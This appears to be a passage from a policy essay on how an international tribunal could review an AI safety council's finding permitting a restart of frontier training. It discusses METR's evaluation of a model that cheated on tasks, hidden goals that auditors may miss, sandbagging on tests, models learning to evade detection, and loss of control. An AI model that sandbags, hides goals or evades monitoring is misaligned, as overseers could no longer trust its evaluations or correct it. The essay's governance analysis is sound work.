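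The tribunal could also ask whether METR's rule of counting cheating as failure suits the council's criterion, a problem judges can see without evaluating any code. METR uses the rule because it wants to know which tasks a model can complete without cheating, whereas the council wants to know whether people can monitor the model. A model that cheats on more of the tasks it could have solved honestly gets a shorter time horizon, so it looks safer by the council's criterion even though it may be harder to monitor.

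Finally, the tribunal could check whether the conclusion still holds under a different choice. In the sandeel case, the predicted benefit to seabirds was smaller under the lower estimate of fishing but did not disappear. Here the conclusion changes when cheating counts as success, so the council would have to report that result and explain why it did not rely on it.

The council might have a good explanation. METR thought its task suite could not reliably measure values as high as 270 hours. It also looked at other test scores and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals. A tribunal should not reject a finding because one number is unreliable if other evidence supports the same conclusion. But the other scores came from OpenAI, so the tribunal would want to know whether anyone else had checked them.

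### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof could decide Kenya's case by itself. No one has tested the methods on larger models, so neither Kenya nor the governments defending the finding can prove whether the success rate will fall below 95%, and whichever side has to prove its claim will lose.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that AI developers should bear the burden of proof, because they ought to understand the danger of their products before selling them. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the ICJ, in a dispute over French nuclear tests, which reasoned that the party creating a possibly irreversible danger may hold most of the information about it. That reasoning fits AI developers well. The article concedes that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ held that a precautionary approach does not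 in itself reverse the burden.

A treaty can solve this by stating the rule. The article describes a similar provision in a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

If those who want to resume training bear the whole burden of proof, they may never be able to meet it, because the only convincing test may need a larger model than the treaty allows. The treaty could let the technical body approve one supervised run slightly above the limit, with the methods tested at each stage. That run would carry some risk, but less than a general restart based on a guess about larger models.

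The WTO's approach would work well in ordinary disputes. Kenya would have to identify a specific gap in the council's reasoning, and the governments defending the finding would have to fill it. If the evidence then remained evenly balanced, the halt would continue.

### What counts as adequate

The eleven experts may agree about the science but differ in how much risk they will accept. They might all expect auditors to miss 5% of hidden goals, with seven finding that acceptable and four not. In that case, more data would not change the vote.

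A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of disagreement compare. Assume that developers train 20 large models a year and that one in 100 develops a dangerous hidden goal. If auditors miss 5% of these goals, there will be an average of 0.01 undetected cases a year, or one a century. If they miss 8%, as the minority predicts, the average rises by 60% to 0.016 a year, or one about every 60 years. For someone who considers even one undetected case a century unacceptable, the scientific dispute matters little because both rates are too high.

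If a dangerous model could harm people everywhere, states cannot each choose their own level of risk, as they do for food. The most cautious state could set the level for everyone, which would give it a veto, or the member governments could vote on it. The council is the worst body to decide, because its members were not chosen for how much risk to other people's lives they would accept.

The member governments should therefore set a figure in advance, such as the largest share of hidden goals that auditors may miss. The council would estimate the share that auditors actually miss, and the tribunal would review that estimate. If the treaty says only "adequate", the tribunal could still send the finding back and ask the council to separate its estimate of the risk from its opinion about whether the risk is acceptable.

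### Experts who depend on developers for evidence

Kenya's scientists cannot check the audits unless someone gives them access to the models. Even outside evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI gave METR special access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with fewer safeguards and its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

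METR said it did not change its conclusions and had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An honest expert in this position may be unable to tell a tribunal everything relevant.

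The pool of candidates is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and mention a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Many of the best-informed candidates would therefore have a financial interest in the restart, and some of the others will have publicly called for a halt. The rule that excluded JECFA's scientists from judging criticism of their own work could also exclude council members, the people who designed the council's tests, and the developers' staff.

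Giving experts access matters more than finding experts with no opinions. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, officials from a technical body would test models at the body's facilities or at monitored data centres. The draft would also cancel contract terms that stop people reporting treaty violations. A dispute clause could similarly cancel any term that lets a company block an expert's testimony, while allowing the tribunal to keep trade secrets out of its published ruling.

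The draft is less helpful to a challenger. Governments may receive only a summary of the test results, and they can access models they did not train only if the owner agrees. Kenya would be asking the tribunal to overturn a finding without having seen the evidence for it. At a minimum, two or three scientists chosen by Kenya should be able to examine the audits under a promise of secrecy and run some of their own.

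### Annul the finding or send it back

If Kenya wins, the tribunal could annul the finding, as the ICJ in effect did when it ordered Japan to revoke its whaling permits. The halt would continue, and the council would have to start again. The tribunal could instead send the finding back with specific questions, such as why the council expects its results to hold for larger models. The WTO Appellate Body could not send cases back, which is partly why the EC's revised hormone ban was left without a ruling.

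Sending the finding back makes sense for most of the defects in Kenya's case, because the council may have had good reasons that it failed to write down. Annulment makes more sense if the council never tested the methods or if several members had hidden financial interests in a restart. The halt should continue either way, because under the treaty it can end only after a valid finding.

The council might just add a paragraph defending its original decision, so the tribunal should briefly check whether the new paragraph contains an argument. The tribunal should have no power to order training to resume, because a flaw in the case against resuming would not prove that resuming is safe.

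### Continue or stop during the review

The tribunal must first decide whether training may begin while the case is pending. If it may, the ruling could come too late. The International Court of Justice took 46 months to decide the whaling case. If time horizons doubled every four months, a rate close to estimates published in 2026, they would grow by a factor of about 2,900 in that period. If models could handle one-hour tasks when the case began, models at its end could handle tasks that take a person about a year and a half of full-time work. This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the trend would continue or how fast progress would be after a halt.

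Letting developers train models but not release them would help only partly, because a model can do harm during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Someone could also steal a dangerous model once it exists, and a ruling that its training was unlawful would not remove the stolen copies.

If training has to wait for a ruling, any challenge works as a temporary veto. Kenya could delay the restart for 46 months with a weak case, and other states could then bring their own. Even if each case were limited to 60 days, 20 states challenging the finding one after another could delay training for more than three years. Developers outside the treaty might use that time to catch up.

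A faster procedure would reduce both problems. In the whaling case, the two sides' written arguments took 21 months. More than 15 months then passed before the hearings, and the judges took another eight and a half months to decide. An AI tribunal could save most of the time spent on written arguments if the council had to publish, along with its finding, its data, its reasons and any dissent. The parties would argue only about that record. Judges and technical advisers appointed in advance could hold a hearing within weeks.

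The treaty could then pause the restart automatically for 60 days after a finding, and require all challenges to go into one case. At the assumed rate of doubling, time horizons would have grown by about 40% in 60 days, so the pause would delay progress by a real but limited amount. It would end unless the tribunal found a serious gap in the council's reasoning and extended it. Kenya would probably get an extension, because the missing explanation is visible on a first reading of the report, but a state that objected only to AI in general would not.

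A tribunal working this fast will make more mistakes. It would do better to limit itself to a few questions about the council's reasoning than to attempt a judgment like the ICJ's in the whaling case in two months. If it needs more time, it should have to explain why, so that it cannot extend the pause indefinitely without ruling.

### Would states accept it?

Governments may refuse to let judges rule on a technology they consider vital to their security. Japan withdrew its consent to further cases over marine research after losing the whaling case, and AI matters far more to the great powers than whaling does. Scher and colleagues leave disputes to a council that the United States and China control. They also acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its security.

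Common institutions have attracted some interest. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), written largely by researchers at Beijing institutions, calls for a global system centred on the United Nations and looks for lessons in how states govern other fields. But it is much easier for states to support such a system than to agree that they can be sued in it.

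*Treaty-Following AI* notes that states may find the monitoring in an AI agreement hard to accept, and may exploit loopholes. As a partial remedy, it proposes AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. Such agents might refuse to help with a banned training run, but someone would still have to decide whether the council had validly lifted the ban. If each government's agents followed that government's own interpretation, the dispute would remain.

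The best reply is to ask states to give up very little. The tribunal could only tell the council to explain its finding or do more work. It would not order inspections, publish secrets or set defence policy, and governments would still decide how much risk to accept. They might prefer this to the alternative in the draft treaty, under which a state that fears a dangerous training run may resort to sabotage or military strikes. This may still not persuade the United States or China. Without them, a tribunal could expose weak reasoning but probably could not stop a restart.

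### Is the science ready for review?

Another objection is that AI safety research is too immature for anyone to judge whether methods are adequate. Finke says researchers have no agreed, precise way to turn progress in interpretability into a condition for relaxing a treaty. Good test results can also be ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

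*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a similar worry in one of its examples. Any evaluation may be inadequate if a model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) or if evaluators have failed to imagine how it could go wrong. People would then have to decide whether to proceed while still uncertain about safety.

If the science cannot show that the methods are adequate, the council's finding lacks support. A tribunal should still review the finding, because it can identify that lack of support without solving the scientific problem. Governments may still decide to accept the uncertainty and resume training if the treaty allows it, but they should then have to defend the decision openly as a policy choice rather than present it as a scientific conclusion.

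A decision record like the one in the example could also be useful to a tribunal. In it, decision-makers note what they do not understand, where they are relying on other people's judgement and any remaining unease. If the council kept such a record, Kenya could compare the council's private doubts with its public confidence. Members might write less candidly if they expected lawyers to read it, so the tribunal should not treat every recorded doubt as proof that the finding is wrong.

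### When a mistake cannot be undone

The last objection is that a legal process assumes someone can correct its errors. The WTO can authorise sanctions after an unlawful ban, and whale populations can recover if hunting stops. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that people may have only one chance to get advanced AI right, because they could not correct a system that had escaped their control. If so, when a tribunal wrongly upholds the council's finding, there may be no later opportunity for anyone to correct the error.

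Abolishing review would not remove this danger, because the council's finding would take effect unchecked. The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to hold the review before training starts, to keep the halt in place when the evidence is evenly balanced, and to raise the limit in small steps. A tenfold increase depends on a long extrapolation, whereas a twofold increase would let the council test its prediction on slightly larger models before anyone trained much larger ones.

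Delay can also do irreversible harm, if people die whom safe AI would have helped doctors save. This is a reason to set short deadlines and reject weak challenges quickly. But developers could still train the models once the council had filled the gaps in its reasoning, whereas no ruling could reverse a loss of control.
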